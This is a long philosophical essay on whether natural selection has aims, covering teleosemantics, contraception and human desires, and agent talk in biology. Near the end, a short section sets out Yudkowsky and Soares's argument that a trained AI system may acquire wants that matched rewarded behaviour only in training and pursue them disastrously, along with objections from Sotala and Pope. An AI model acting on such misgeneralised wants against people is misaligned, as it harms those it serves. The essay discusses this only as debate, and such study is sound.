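Some philosophers use selection to explain how a state inside an animal can be about something. Ruth Millikan published the fullest version in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and David Papineau and Karen Neander developed others. They start from the idea of a function, which is roughly whatever earlier things of a kind did that explains why there are more of them. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them to leave young with hearts, so pumping is the function of a heart. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function and is failing at it. A heart that makes no noise is not failing at anything, because making noise is not its function.

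Function in this sense provides a standard for doing well or badly without anyone having to set it. The same idea can give content to an animal's inner states. When a frog sees a speck, a signal passes from its eye to the parts of its brain that control the tongue. If the signal's function is to bring about snapping when there is food, it means something like "food there". If the speck is a pellet, the signal is false and the frog has made a mistake, even if it never finds out.

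Millikan, Neander and Papineau disagree about what the frog's signal means. Millikan looks at the parts of the frog that use the signal. The tongue and the stomach helped the frog's ancestors only when the signal coincided with food, so she says it means food. Neander looks instead at the visual system that produces the signal. That system was good at detecting small dark moving things but could not tell which ones were food, so in her view the signal means that a small dark thing is moving. The system is then working perfectly when it responds to a pellet, even though the snap doesn't feed the frog. Papineau starts with animals that have both beliefs and desires, and says that a belief's content is the condition under which the actions it leads to would satisfy the desires behind them. The mother gives the antibiotic because she wants her son well, and her belief about the drug is true if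 giving it would make him well. Papineau accepts that the frog's signal may have no precise content if the frog has no separate beliefs and desires.

Millikan chooses one of the two properties that the imaginary ponds gave no basis for choosing between, and Neander chooses the other. Each bases the choice on a view about which part of the frog matters, and the history of selection is the same for both.

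Fodor thought that such theories were hopeless. If "selected for catching flies" is itself intensional, it cannot explain how anything comes to have content, because it already assumes what needs explaining. Block and Kitcher's reply removes most of that circularity, since a causal relation between properties assumes no content. Fodor's other complaint, known as the disjunction problem, is harder to answer. In the ancestral pond, snapping at flies and snapping at flies-or-pellets caught the same food, so it is unclear why a pellet should count as an error and not as one of the things the signal means. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three philosophers with links to Rutgers, where Fodor taught, said nobody ever solved this problem. The post disagrees that the whole effort failed, arguing that the theories made progress without settling everything.

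Other critics doubt that history matters to content. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagine a patient who loses the ability to form certain beliefs after brain damage and regains it when surgeons fit a silicon implant. It would be absurd, they say, for her to complain that the implant restored her beliefs but had the wrong evolutionary history. The implant arguably does have a history of selection, because engineers chose its design for doing what the damaged part used to do. But a part with the same structure that formed by accident would presumably work just as well, and the patient would probably not care how it had formed.

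Even if these theories are right, they imply aims only for things that selection produces. A frog's snapping descends from earlier snapping that worked, but natural selection has no such history, because there was never a population of rival selection processes in which those less effective at increasing reproduction died out. Natural selection therefore has no function by the test under which the heart has one. Some things that affect how evolution proceeds, such as the DNA repair genes in Lenski's bacteria, do have functions, but they are parts of organisms.

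Mistakes are also hard to find in natural selection. Intentions can fail, so Fodor asks whether Mother Nature could intend to select for one thing and fail. Drift comes closest to such a failure, but when a rockfall kills the fastest wolf, nothing in the wolf population has made a mistake.

### Survival, copies or existence

Sober had to stipulate that reaching the bottom of his toy counted as success. If he had chosen staying at the top instead, the toy would have selected for being large. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini objected that what the toy selects for therefore depends on its user. Sober agreed, but said that in nature no one needs to stipulate success, because selection is for traits that enhance survival and reproduction.

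Survival and reproduction often go together, as being a fly and being food do for the frog, and we can ask in the same way which of them matters. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns once and dies within weeks, yet this way of life has spread, so individual survival matters only as a means. An animal that sacrifices an offspring so that its brother can have three reduces its own reproduction but increases its inclusive fitness. The mouse's *t* haplotype can gain copies while lowering its carriers' inclusive fitness. A driving Y chromosome can increase its share of the next generation while reducing the number of copies of itself that will ever exist. "Alleles that increase their share" fits all these cases, but it describes genes, and selection may not be restricted to them.

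Katja Grace, who studies the future of artificial intelligence, argues that natural selection in its broadest sense favours existence, and that genes are only one place where it happens. The things we find around us will be those that readily come into being, last a long time and cause more things like themselves. These include animals, ideas that stick in the mind, tools that are easy to copy, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Grace was responding to the complaint that people have stopped doing what selection favoured them for, and she thinks they may be doing very well if the measure is existence.

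Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety, replied that no one can infer such a measure from the history of life. He compares evolution to reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The history so far is what we would expect if the reward were for copies of genes in actual DNA. It is equally consistent with a reward for copies in DNA or in accurate simulations of it, for copies in anything that works like DNA, for existing and proliferating in general, and so on without end. If people one day replaced their DNA with an artificial molecule, some of these rewards would be very high and others would be zero. Byrnes sees no point in asking which reward is the true one.

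Some of the items on his list conflict with the history of evolution. Influenza viruses carry their genes in RNA and evolve resistance to drugs much as bacteria do, so a rule that counted only DNA would leave out part of what we already call natural selection. We can also predict that if organisms with artificial genes started to breed, and some variants left more descendants than others, those variants would spread. Grace and someone who counted only DNA could agree about every birth and death that followed, and disagree only about whether to call it a success.

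We could find out a learning program's objective by reading the reward someone wrote into its code, and we could ask the moth breeder what they were selecting for. The history of life contains no written reward and no breeder, so the question of which objective natural selection really has seems unanswerable, even with complete evidence.

A post on the forum LessWrong reaches a similar result by asking which organisms evolution has favoured most. If we count individuals, the winner is supposedly a tiny marine bacterium, *Pelagibacter communis*, with about 10<sup>28</sup> of them. If we measure total mass, it is plants, probably trees, and if we measure energy flow, it is algae and grasses. The post reports finding no measure on which humans come first, though a commenter proposed the energy a species controls, including the fuel in its engines.

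Other commenters objected that selection works within populations, which rules out this contest as it did the one between chickens and ants. But the same difficulty can arise within a single species. An aspen can spread by sending up new trunks from its roots, so a whole grove can be one plant. To judge whether an aspen with a thousand trunks has reproduced more than one with ten seedlings, someone first has to decide whether a trunk is an offspring or a part of the same plant.

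### Selection for lasting

Pando, an aspen grove of about 40 hectares in Utah, is a single plant thousands of years old. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) uses it to argue that complex adaptations can arise without reproduction or a population. Building on work by Frédéric Bouchard and others, he replaces Lewontin's three principles with three conditions: a thing's features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and the variation is slow enough for improvements to survive until others are added. Pando's trunks come up in different places, and those in good soil live longer. New trunks appear within 30 or 40 metres of a parent, so dense patches build up where conditions suit them. The grove comes to fit the ground it grows on, though it has had no offspring or competitors.

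Arthur uses a combination lock with 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, to show why the gradual build-up matters. At one random combination per second, hitting a chosen phrase takes $26^{23}$ seconds on average, or about $10^{25}$ years. If each wheel instead stays put once it shows the right letter, the average falls to about $23 \times 26$ seconds, or ten minutes, even if the wheels have to come right in a fixed order. The lock doesn't have to copy itself for this to work, but someone has to choose the phrase. Evolution, Arthur says, is not searching for a particular target, and in nature a state counts as an improvement only because it lasts.

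Arthur's conditions are narrower than Grace's idea of existence. When granite weathers, the feldspar and mica dissolve and the quartz remains as sand. Arthur calls this a sieve, because it only filters what was already there and produces nothing new to build on. The rocks at the bottom of Grace's mountain would presumably fail his conditions for the same reason. But he counts the training of neural networks as cumulative selection, and he admits that his account may fit too many processes.

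Lasting is also a different outcome from reproducing. In DaisyWorld, a model of a planet, black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings. If they are the only daisies, they heat the planet past the temperature at which they grow best, until the heat slows their reproduction so much that the warming stops. The planet then stays at that temperature, so its longest-lasting state is one in which daisies grow less well than they could.

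Arthur treats ordinary natural selection as a special case, in which the thing that lasts is the make-up of a population. He gives the example of finches among which small beaks have a slight advantage, $a$. If $x$ is the share of birds with small beaks, that share changes in each generation by about

$$\Delta x \approx a\,x(1 - x)$$

With $a = 0.1$, a population with 50 per cent small beaks changes by 2.5 percentage points, and one with 90 per cent changes by only 0.9. Arthur concludes that the second state is more persistent and that selection favours it. But a population with only 10 per cent small beaks also changes by 0.9 points, so by this measure it is just as persistent. The population at 90 per cent is close to having only small beaks, while the one at 10 per cent is slowly moving away from large ones. To know this, we need to know which birds leave more young.

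## People who use contraception

The mother whose son had pneumonia has two children, wants no more, and takes the pill. She would do almost anything for her son, but she has never wondered how many copies of her alleles exist. This is common. The United Nations estimates that more than 850 million women use a modern method of contraception. It also estimates that births per woman worldwide fell from about five in the 1960s to 2.25 in 2024. In South Korea the figure for 2024 was 0.75. If it stayed there, a thousand women would have about 366 daughters, who would have about 134 daughters of their own.

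People are products of natural selection, as moths and beetles are, and they care about things, but few care about having as many descendants as possible. Some writers call this a failure, or even a rebellion against the process that made us. That description makes sense only if people ought to have wanted what selection favours.

### How a cause gets mistaken for a wish

The mother eats cake because it tastes good. A biologist can explain why she likes the taste. Her ancestors who liked sweet things ate more ripe fruit, got through lean seasons more often and left more children. The taste exists because it raised inclusive fitness, but even if fitness is what the taste is for, it doesn't follow that deep down she eats cake in order to have more children.

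The last step confuses the cause of a motive with its object. A man may be afraid of dogs because one bit him when he was four, but he fears the dog in front of him and may have forgotten the bite. The mother's liking for sugar evolved because it helped her ancestors reproduce, but she would like cake just as much if she were sterile. Wanting, unlike selection, depends on how a person thinks of a thing, so she can want cake without wanting any of the effects that eating sweet food once had.

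Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, attribute the mistake to a resemblance between evolution and some parts of the mind. Both involve feedback. In evolution, the effects of a trait influence how common it becomes, while these parts of the mind adjust behaviour until a state that the brain represents comes about. People therefore slide from calling fitness evolution's "goal" to calling it the organism's goal, and end up treating each animal as an agent striving on evolution's behalf.

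Timing is another reason to distinguish the two. An animal gets its genes at conception, so today's births and deaths can affect the design of future animals but not its own. Tooby and Cosmides therefore say that when an animal's behavior suits its surroundings, this is because those surroundings still resemble the ones its ancestors lived in.

In 1988 the evolutionary researcher Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species could come from a single underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different circumstances. Such a rule would explain why people have larger families in some places than in others. But it explains family size poorly in rich countries, where most couples could feed and raise five or six children and choose to have one or two. Tooby and Cosmides accept that treating animals as if they maximised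 fitness can be useful for building models. They object only when people take this as a fact about the animals.

### Sugar, then and now

Calling the taste for sugar an adaptation is a claim about its past. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) writes that it is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone reproduce now. He also thinks that counting people's children is a poor way to find out what a trait evolved to do. Even if fever evolved because it fights infection, people with the highest fevers may have fewer children than people without a fever, because they were the most ill.

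Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, which takes its title from a sentence by Tooby and Cosmides. He uses the example of a screwdriver to separate cause, shape, consequence and meaning. The cause was a designer who pictured someone turning a screw, and the shape is a handle and a blade. The consequence may be a cut hand if the blade slips. The meaning depends on the user, since a murderer may buy the screwdriver as a weapon and a child may use it as a chisel. Only the shape is in the screwdriver itself, so the screwdriver does not change to fit a different kind of screw, whatever the designer had in mind.

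Taste buds exist because a long series of people liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. A molecular sensor in the taste bud connects to brain circuits that make a person want more of whatever she has just eaten. Neither the sensor nor the circuits contain anything about children. When ice cream appeared, with more sugar, fat and salt than any ancestral food, they worked as before.

*Adaptation executors*, a short LessWrong page, argues that if taste buds adjusted to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. This doesn't happen, which counts against the idea, but some tastes do adjust. In 1936 the psychobiologist Curt Richter removed rats' adrenal glands, which made them lose salt in their urine. The rats kept themselves alive by drinking much more salty water than usual. Animals have often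 run short of salt, so an appetite that rises with the shortage could evolve, whereas a surplus of cheeseburgers is too recent for a similar adjustment to have evolved.

Yudkowsky is less convincing when he says that eating chocolate leads to getting fat, to fewer dates and so to fewer children. That is plausible, but in a study published in 2010, Stephen Byars and colleagues found that heavier women in Framingham, Massachusetts, had slightly more children, and they predicted that selection would make the women's descendants a little stouter. Having children may itself add weight, so the result does not show that eating chocolate raises fitness. The argument requires only Symons's point that the taste for chocolate would be the same whether eating it raised or lowered fitness.

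Symons has a better example of an old motive that now does harm. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, about half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals. To earn a twelve-hour supply, an Efe might walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back. Men who smoked were poorer, and poorer men were less likely to find wives. Symons sees no reason to expect smoking to have a hidden benefit, because tobacco acts on parts of the brain that evolved without it. A researcher who assumed that the Efe were maximising fitness would have to look for one. Symons thinks such new conditions are natural experiments, and that fast food may reveal more about human appetite than the diet of hunter-gatherers does.

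People still have goals. It is useful to say that a chess program tries to win, even though it is executing instructions. Likewise, people use their evolved planning abilities to pursue food, warmth, company and the safety of their children.

### Why no one is born wanting fitness

Selection might have produced people who wanted only fitness. Yudkowsky imagines them in another 2007 essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. They would eat because they had reasoned that people who starve leave no descendants, and they would give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful. They would have no interest in sex with a condom. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she used more of the family's resources than she contributed, then kill herself.

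Such people would not need a separate urge to eat if they knew they had to eat. Yudkowsky therefore thinks they are possible in principle, but that they never evolved because animals were learning from rewards for hundreds of millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal cannot work out that fat eaten in autumn will be stored, keep it alive through winter and allow it to mate in spring. But its brain can make fat taste good as it is eaten, and it can learn where to get more. Selection favoured rewards that came soon after the behaviour and had, on average, led to more descendants much later.

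When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to get what they already liked. Selection could not replace all the old rewards with the single aim of increasing inclusive fitness, as a programmer might have, just as it could not redesign the backward retina. That aim would also have been hard to state. Biologists defined inclusive fitness only in the twentieth century, and it is easy to get wrong. For instance, relatedness depends only on shared variation within a population, so chimpanzees don't count as close kin just because they share most of our DNA.

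Yudkowsky concludes that evolution is stupid, but wanting fitness might not have been an advantage even if it had been easy to evolve. A forager who had to estimate how each berry would affect the number of her great-grandchildren would decide slowly and often be wrong. A sweet tooth would usually lead her to the right choice faster. For most of human history, people who liked fruit and loved their babies may well have left more descendants than anyone whose goal was to have descendants.

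Human desires came from many changes in ancestral brains, each of which spread because of what it did at the time. They were never parts of one desire, although he also writes that selection's single goal splintered into "a thousand shards of desire".

### Sotala's case that nothing broke

Kaj Sotala agrees that people don't want fitness as such, but in the essay that introduced the moth breeder, he denies that contraception separated people from what selection had made them want. He rejects the story that selection gave people a desire for sex, which led to children until the pill broke the connection. Children need years of care to survive, so a desire for sex could never have been enough. People must also have wanted to have children and look after them, and they still do. Those desires always competed with others, and the balance depended on circumstances. Sotala thinks selection produced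 a way of weighing all these desires, and that people who stop at one child, or have none, are still using it.

His main evidence is that people limited their families long before modern contraception. He quotes the anthropologist David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood* on several South American societies. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family, and in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. European history also supports him. French couples began having much smaller families in the late eighteenth century, probably mostly by withdrawal, and in most of western Europe the birth rate had fallen steeply by the 1930s, a generation before the pill.

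The anthropological cases support him less than they seem to. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado, who reconstructed the life histories of the Ache, found that women living in the forest had borne about eight children each. Even if a fifth of those children were killed, the families would still be much larger than a typical modern one. The Tapirapé did limit their families strictly, but they grew manioc and other crops, so they are a poor example of how foragers behave. The anthropologist Charles Wagley argued that this limit helped explain why they dwindled after epidemics while a related people without one recovered. The Ayoreo killings often involved babies born before the mother had a stable partner, and some of these women later raised other children, so they may have been delaying motherhood more than limiting it.

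Sotala also borrows the economist Robin Hanson's idea that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers, who had fewer children than farmers. Foragers did have fewer children, but the difference is too small to explain the modern fall in births. In 1993 Gillian Bentley and colleagues compared traditional societies and found averages of about 5.6 births per woman among foragers and 6.6 among intensive farmers. Going from farming to foraging would therefore lower the average by about one birth per woman, while falling to South Korea's level lowers it by nearly six.

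His claim that most people still want children is better supported. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of adults neither had children nor wanted any, and infers that the other 78 per cent either have or want them. The figure matches a Michigan survey by Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal in which some of the others were undecided, so his inference goes slightly too far. But in a survey of 14 countries for the United Nations Population Fund, published in 2025, 39 per cent of people said that lack of money had affected, or would affect, their chances of having the family they wanted. Part of the fall in births comes from people having fewer children than they want.

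### What people choose when the goods come apart

When several things usually come together, we can find out which of them someone wants by offering them separately, as with the frog's imaginary ponds. Modern medicine and law make it possible to separate reproduction from the things that usually come with it.

| Choice | Sex | A child to raise | Copies of one's alleles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with contraception | Yes | No | No |
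| Adopting an unrelated baby | No | Yes | No |
| Donating sperm to a clinic | No | No | Yes |

Sperm banks advertise for donors and usually pay them. If men wanted copies of their alleles, we might expect them to queue and even pay to donate, since a donor can have more children than most fathers for a few hours of his time, and other people will raise them. A few men do donate on a huge scale. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a Dutchman to stop after he had fathered at least 550 children. It isn't clear that even he wanted copies of his alleles, since his lawyer said he wanted to help people who couldn't otherwise become parents.

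People everywhere commonly use contraception, and some go through years of interviews to adopt. Many couples do care about genes, and they often try several rounds of fertility treatment before they consider adoption because they want a biological child. But they usually stop after one or two children, so they want a child of their own rather than as many copies of their genes as possible. If a mother caring for a sick son learned that the hospital had swapped him at birth, she might search for her biological son, but she would keep giving the boy she raised his medicine.

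These choices are strong evidence against a hidden desire for fitness. They don't help decide between Yudkowsky and Sotala, because both say that people love sex and their children. Sotala came to see this in the discussion below his essay, where he accepted that old motives can have very different effects in new conditions. He said he was objecting to the stronger claim that what people do now has nothing to do with what selection made them want.

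One of Sotala's commenters thought the weaker claim was enough, because some motives, such as curiosity or the fear of death, are tied to hardly any particular behaviour. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then people with the same fears as their ancestors wiped out smallpox. Sotala answered that the ancestors would have understood why anyone wanted to. Both are right, because people were acting on an old motive in a new way.

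The remaining disagreement is about whether anything has gone wrong, and the answer depends on whether we look at people's motives or at the effects of those motives. When we compare motives with those people had before, a general loss of the desire for children would count against Sotala's reading, but the surveys suggest that this hasn't happened. To tell whether the motives still have the effect that made them spread, we need to know whether small families leave more descendants than large ones.

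Having fewer babies may sometimes have left people with more descendants. In 1986 Nicholas Blurton Jones calculated that !Kung women in the Kalahari, who carried their infants on long walks to gather food, would raise the most surviving children by having one about every four years. Others have disputed his figures, but the reasoning is sound, since a mother who has a second baby too soon may lose both. Small families could also leave more descendants today if their children grew up richer and went on to have more children.

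Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) tested this with records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and of their descendants. Over four generations, people who had fewer children had better educated and better paid descendants, but they did not have more descendants, although limiting family size may once have had that effect. The result favours Yudkowsky's reading, but it is also consistent with Sotala's view that parents were weighing the cost of children much as people always have.

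### Selection among people who plan their families

Natural selection still acts on people who use contraception. An inherited inclination to have children would spread among them. Suppose a fifth of a population are keen to have children and average 2.2 each, while the rest average 1.4, and everyone has exactly the same inclination as their parents. The keen group would grow to 28 per cent of the population in one generation and 60 per cent in four, by which time the average family would have gone from 1.56 children to 1.88.

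The real effect is much weaker, because the number of children people have is only slightly related to the number their parents had. In most modern populations the correlation is about 0.1 to 0.2, and part of that comes from upbringing. Genes also have some influence. Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen (1999) studied Danish twins and found that this influence varied between generations and seemed stronger when couples could choose how many children to have. Contraception may therefore have given selection new differences to act on.

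So far the measured changes are small. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) examined the DNA of about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. Genetic variants associated with more education became slightly rarer, at about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade, because people who carried more of them had fewer children, and later. In Framingham, selection favoured women who had their first child earlier and reached menopause later.

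If births do recover in this way, it will be because heritable traits that lead to more births have spread, not because selection responds to contraception itself. A desire for fitness could be one of these traits, but so could a stronger love of babies, a dislike of planning, or a tendency to forget the pill. As with Wade's beetles, knowing only that the numbers would change would not be enough to predict how the change would come about.

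### Can people betray natural selection?

We might say that a daughter betrayed her father if she promised him grandchildren and then had herself sterilised, since he trusted her and she disappointed his hopes. The moth breeder could at least be disappointed if his light moths turned dark, but natural selection has no hopes, and nobody promised it anything. Someone who says that people have betrayed it is treating a past regularity, that certain motives led to more descendants, as an instruction. Sotala's remark that we have "stayed loyal" to what evolution gave us has the same weakness, because acting on our own desires isn't loyalty to anyone.

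The complaint that people who use contraception let evolution down makes sense if we restate it without giving evolution an aim. Some motive became common because it led to more descendants in past conditions, and it now does so less, or not at all. Similarly, a hedgehog rolls into a ball in front of a car because rolling up protected its ancestors from foxes, and we don't think of it as letting evolution down.

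Put this way, the claim needs more detail than the slogan about betrayal, because it has to name the motive, the effect and the condition that changed. Symons points out that a "new environment" is one in which at least one feature, but not every feature, has moved outside its old range. Gravity and the temperature of the womb have not changed, so most of the body still develops as it always did. But sugar has become cheap, and sex need no longer lead to pregnancy. The claim also doesn't imply anything about what people ought to want. If a love of music once helped a woman's ancestors find mates, learning this gives her no reason to enjoy it less now that she listens alone.

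### An inference about artificial intelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky founded, use this history as a warning about AI. Selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, and produced people who love sweetness and invented sucralose, which has almost no calories. Developers train AI systems by rewarding some behaviour, and Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a system may likewise end up with wants that matched that behaviour only during training. Once the system is powerful enough to act in new ways, satisfying those wants could be disastrous for people. Responding to earlier versions of this argument, Sotala had objected that developers can reward one thing consistently, whereas the traits that selection favours keep changing, and that people's concern for their children has lasted remarkably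 well. Quintin Pope, another researcher, objected in 2023 that selection changes genes, which only set up a brain that then learns from scratch, while training changes the AI system itself. He also noted that modern people grew up with ice cream, so they are not ancestral minds moved to new surroundings. He thought a better comparison was how one person's wants develop from her own rewards.

The commenter who discussed smallpox replied that the argument doesn't require selection to have had a goal, or even a constant objective. It requires only that a process favoured certain motives for their effects, and that those effects changed when the surroundings did. This reply succeeds for the same reason as the restated complaint about contraception, but it shows only that such a mismatch can happen. How likely and how large the mismatch would be in AI depends on how closely training resembles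 selection, which is where Pope's objection applies. tailcalled, in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, adds that evolution also made bacteria and trees. If they want nothing, they can't want the wrong thing, so they aren't counterexamples, but they are a reminder that the argument rests largely on a single species.

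## Biologists who speak of natural selection as an agent

A biologist may treat an organism as an agent, writing that a cactus grows spines because it wants to keep animals from eating it. She may also treat natural selection as an agent, writing that selection gave the cactus its spines because selection wants cacti to survive. Samir Okasha calls both habits agential thinking, a term he took from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, and examines them in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He defends the first under certain conditions but thinks biologists should avoid the second.

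Biologists who say that natural selection or an organism "wants" something rarely mean it literally. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say they do it because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha points out that a bee's nervous system is too simple for such a wish to cause this behavior, so "want" here refers to the effect for which the behavior evolved. Interviewed in *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, an episode of the podcast Big Biology, he compares such talk with saying that a suitcase doesn't want to close, which can be useful to say even though it isn't true. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, quotes the biologist J. Arvid Ågren's remark that some scientists find such talk "unnerving, if not downright embarrassing".

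Okasha objects to treating selection as an agent because someone who thinks it has a goal will wrongly expect each generation to be fitter than the last and organisms to end up perfectly adapted. In his review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Robert Wilson says that Okasha examines the main mathematical arguments that selection maximises fitness and finds that they need assumptions that don't always hold. When those assumptions fail, the result can be like the trees that shaded one another until every plant bore less fruit. A biologist can therefore have good evidence that spines serve the cactus without any evidence that selection generally makes plants better off.

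### One goal per animal

Okasha's main condition for treating an organism as an agent is what he calls unity of purpose, which means that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, the organism's own fitness. Biologists can say what a wing or a warning call is for by looking at that trait alone, but only the whole animal wants, tries or prefers. If its traits work against one another, nobody can say what the animal is trying to do.

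The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, can break this unity in an ant. An infected ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a grazing sheep is more likely to swallow it. The climbing helps the fluke, which must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, although the ant's foraging still benefits the ant. A biologist who asks what the ant wants will therefore misunderstand the climbing. Okasha also imagines a mouse gene that makes a mother kill any pup without a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, and biologists could explain why, but it would make no sense to say that the mother was trying to leave more offspring. He thinks that such serious conflicts are unusual, because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them, such as the fair division of chromosomes that the *t* haplotype evades. Most of the time, then, an animal's traits do work together,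 and talk of its goals describes a real pattern.

Wilson doubts that the unity condition can settle when to treat an organism as an agent. People can have conflicting desires and still be agents, like a smoker who craves a cigarette but wants to quit. If unity comes in degrees, it is hard to say when a biologist must stop treating an organism as an agent and treat its genes as agents instead. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (parts of the cell that seeds usually inherit from the mother plant alone) stop the plant from making pollen. Okasha says that stopping pollen production can be a goal of those genes but not of the plant. Wilson replies that we could just as well say that the plant tolerates it.

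His other example is the red fire ant. Workers with two different alleles of the gene *Gp-9* behead queens that have two copies of one of those alleles, probably recognising them by smell. We can say that the other allele "wants" to eliminate its competitor, or that the workers want to kill such queens. Wilson is right that unity of purpose doesn't tell us which to say. But to predict whether the killing will continue, we have to find out which allele leaves more copies, and we can do that under either description.

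Selection meets Okasha's condition less well than the infected ant does. In a single mouse it can favour both the *t* haplotype and an allele that disables *t*, and in one wood it can favour both faster foxes and faster rabbits. If opposed traits make it hard to say what an ant is trying to do, they also make it hard to say what selection is trying to do, because selection produces opposed traits wherever it occurs.

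A newer dispute concerns the stronger claim that all organisms, even bacteria, literally have agency, and that natural selection doesn't explain this agency. DiFrisco and Gawne's *Biological agency* argues that current biology does not support this idea and that there is no evidence it is useful in experiments. The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, says that their target is too broad. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of life risks implying a hidden self-awareness. Both sides are arguing about organisms, and bacteria could have goals even if natural selection has none.

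### Reasons that nobody had

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher behind the intentional stance, was the best-known defender of treating selection as an agent, which he called Mother Nature. Veit mentions that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has also defended the practice. Dennett used the term "free-floating rationales" for good reasons that nobody has in mind. For example, a cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest soon after it hatches. The reason is that the chick then gets all the food, but the chick doesn't know this and neither did anyone else. He held that selection can "choose" a design for one reason and not another without representing either the choice or the reason.

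This is the distinction Sober drew with his toy, put in terms of reasons. Dennett thought the language of reasons was useful because it helps biologists make discoveries. Someone who sees why the chick should get rid of the eggs may look for physical features that help it do so. In 1788 the physician Edward Jenner reported that a newly hatched cuckoo has a hollow in its back that holds an egg, and that the hollow fills in after about twelve days.

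The intentional stance normally explains behaviour by combining a desire with a belief. A mother gives her sick child herbal tea because she wants the child to get better and believes the tea will help. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) argues that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs never add anything to the explanation, because "she simply does what she 'desires' to do". He agrees with Dennett that a purely physical description would miss the real patterns in selection, but thinks a simpler framework can capture them. Hedgehogs roll up in front of cars because rolling up evolved when there were foxes and no cars. A defender of Dennett might say that Mother Nature "believed" there were only foxes, but that belief would just be another name for the same fact, which is enough to predict the behaviour.

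### From changing alleles to a maximising animal

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried since the late 1990s to give agent talk a mathematical basis. On one side he puts Price's equation, which describes changes in allele frequencies. On the other he puts an optimisation problem of the kind that economists use, in which an individual has a set of feasible options and picks whichever gives the highest value of some quantity. For an animal, that quantity is fitness. Grafen then proves four links between the two. Three of them start from how well the animals are doing:

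| How well the animals do | What happens to alleles |
|---|---|
| All of them do as well as possible | No allele is expected to change in frequency, and no feasible mutant would spread |
| All do equally well, but less well than possible | No allele is expected to change in frequency, but some feasible mutant would spread |
| Some do better than others | Each allele's expected change is its covariance with how well its carriers do, divided by the average |

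The fourth link, in the opposite direction, is that if no allele is expected to change in frequency and no feasible mutant would spread, every animal is doing as well as possible.

The links depend on several assumptions. One is that each allele has a fair chance of transmission. The *t* haplotype in mice violates this and breaks the first link, because it can spread even when all the mice do equally well. In his earlier versions, Grafen also assumed that one animal's behaviour could not affect another's success. His 2006 version allows for effects on relatives, provided that separate effects add up, and the animal then maximises inclusive fitness.

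The word "would" also matters. When two alleles persist because animals with one copy of each do best, the allele frequencies stop changing even though many animals are less fit than they could be. Grafen's links still hold, because a mutant allele that made all its carriers as fit as the best animals would spread if it arose. But the links don't imply that such an allele will ever arise. They describe a population at rest at an optimum and leave open whether any real population reaches one, which is why Okasha thinks biologists have to look at organisms to find out.

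Even where Grafen's assumptions hold, it is the organism that maximises, and selection enters the mathematics only as a change in allele frequencies. His results therefore support saying that a cactus wants to keep its spines sharp, but people who cite them in defence of Mother Nature are making a different claim, that selection itself is an agent.

In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner criticizes Okasha for asking how well the concept of an agent describes organisms rather than what it helps biologists predict. He says all models attribute false features to the world. Physicists use masses with no size, and biologists who study rabbit numbers allow for fractions of a rabbit. Gardner argues that the concept of an agent is useful in the same way, because a trait can have a best value only if it is best for an agent with some goal. Once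 a biologist has identified the agent, she can predict what the trait should be like in different conditions and test the prediction. Gardner adds that people easily solve some logical problems when they are about agents but struggle with the same problems in abstract form.

Gardner also thinks that biologists can use theory to choose the right agent. He reads Fisher's fundamental theorem as identifying the individual organism as the agent and fitness as what it is trying to maximise, or inclusive fitness where relatives affect one another. Veit reports that Okasha retorted that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Okasha seems right, since the theorem isn't about aims. But Gardner needs only the weaker claim that the theorem identifies a quantity worth asking about.

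Gardner's own examples fit that weaker point best. When a white blood cell swallows a bacterium, he is willing to treat either the cell, maximising its inclusive fitness, or the whole body as the agent. He regards both descriptions as valid because the cells in a body are nearly identical genetically, so the two lead to the same predictions. Accepting both is sensible if the descriptions are tools, but it would be strange if they were discoveries about whether the cell or the body wants something.

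### The sex ratio, with and without wanting

One male can often fertilise many females, so a population could grow faster if mothers had few sons. Yet in most species mothers have about as many sons as daughters. Fisher's explanation is easy to give by imagining that a gene wants things. Suppose a gene affects the sex of a mother's young and wants as many copies of itself as possible among her grandchildren. Members of the scarcer sex have more young each, as in Sober's example, so the gene wants the mother to produce that sex. Once enough mothers do, that sex is no longer scarce.

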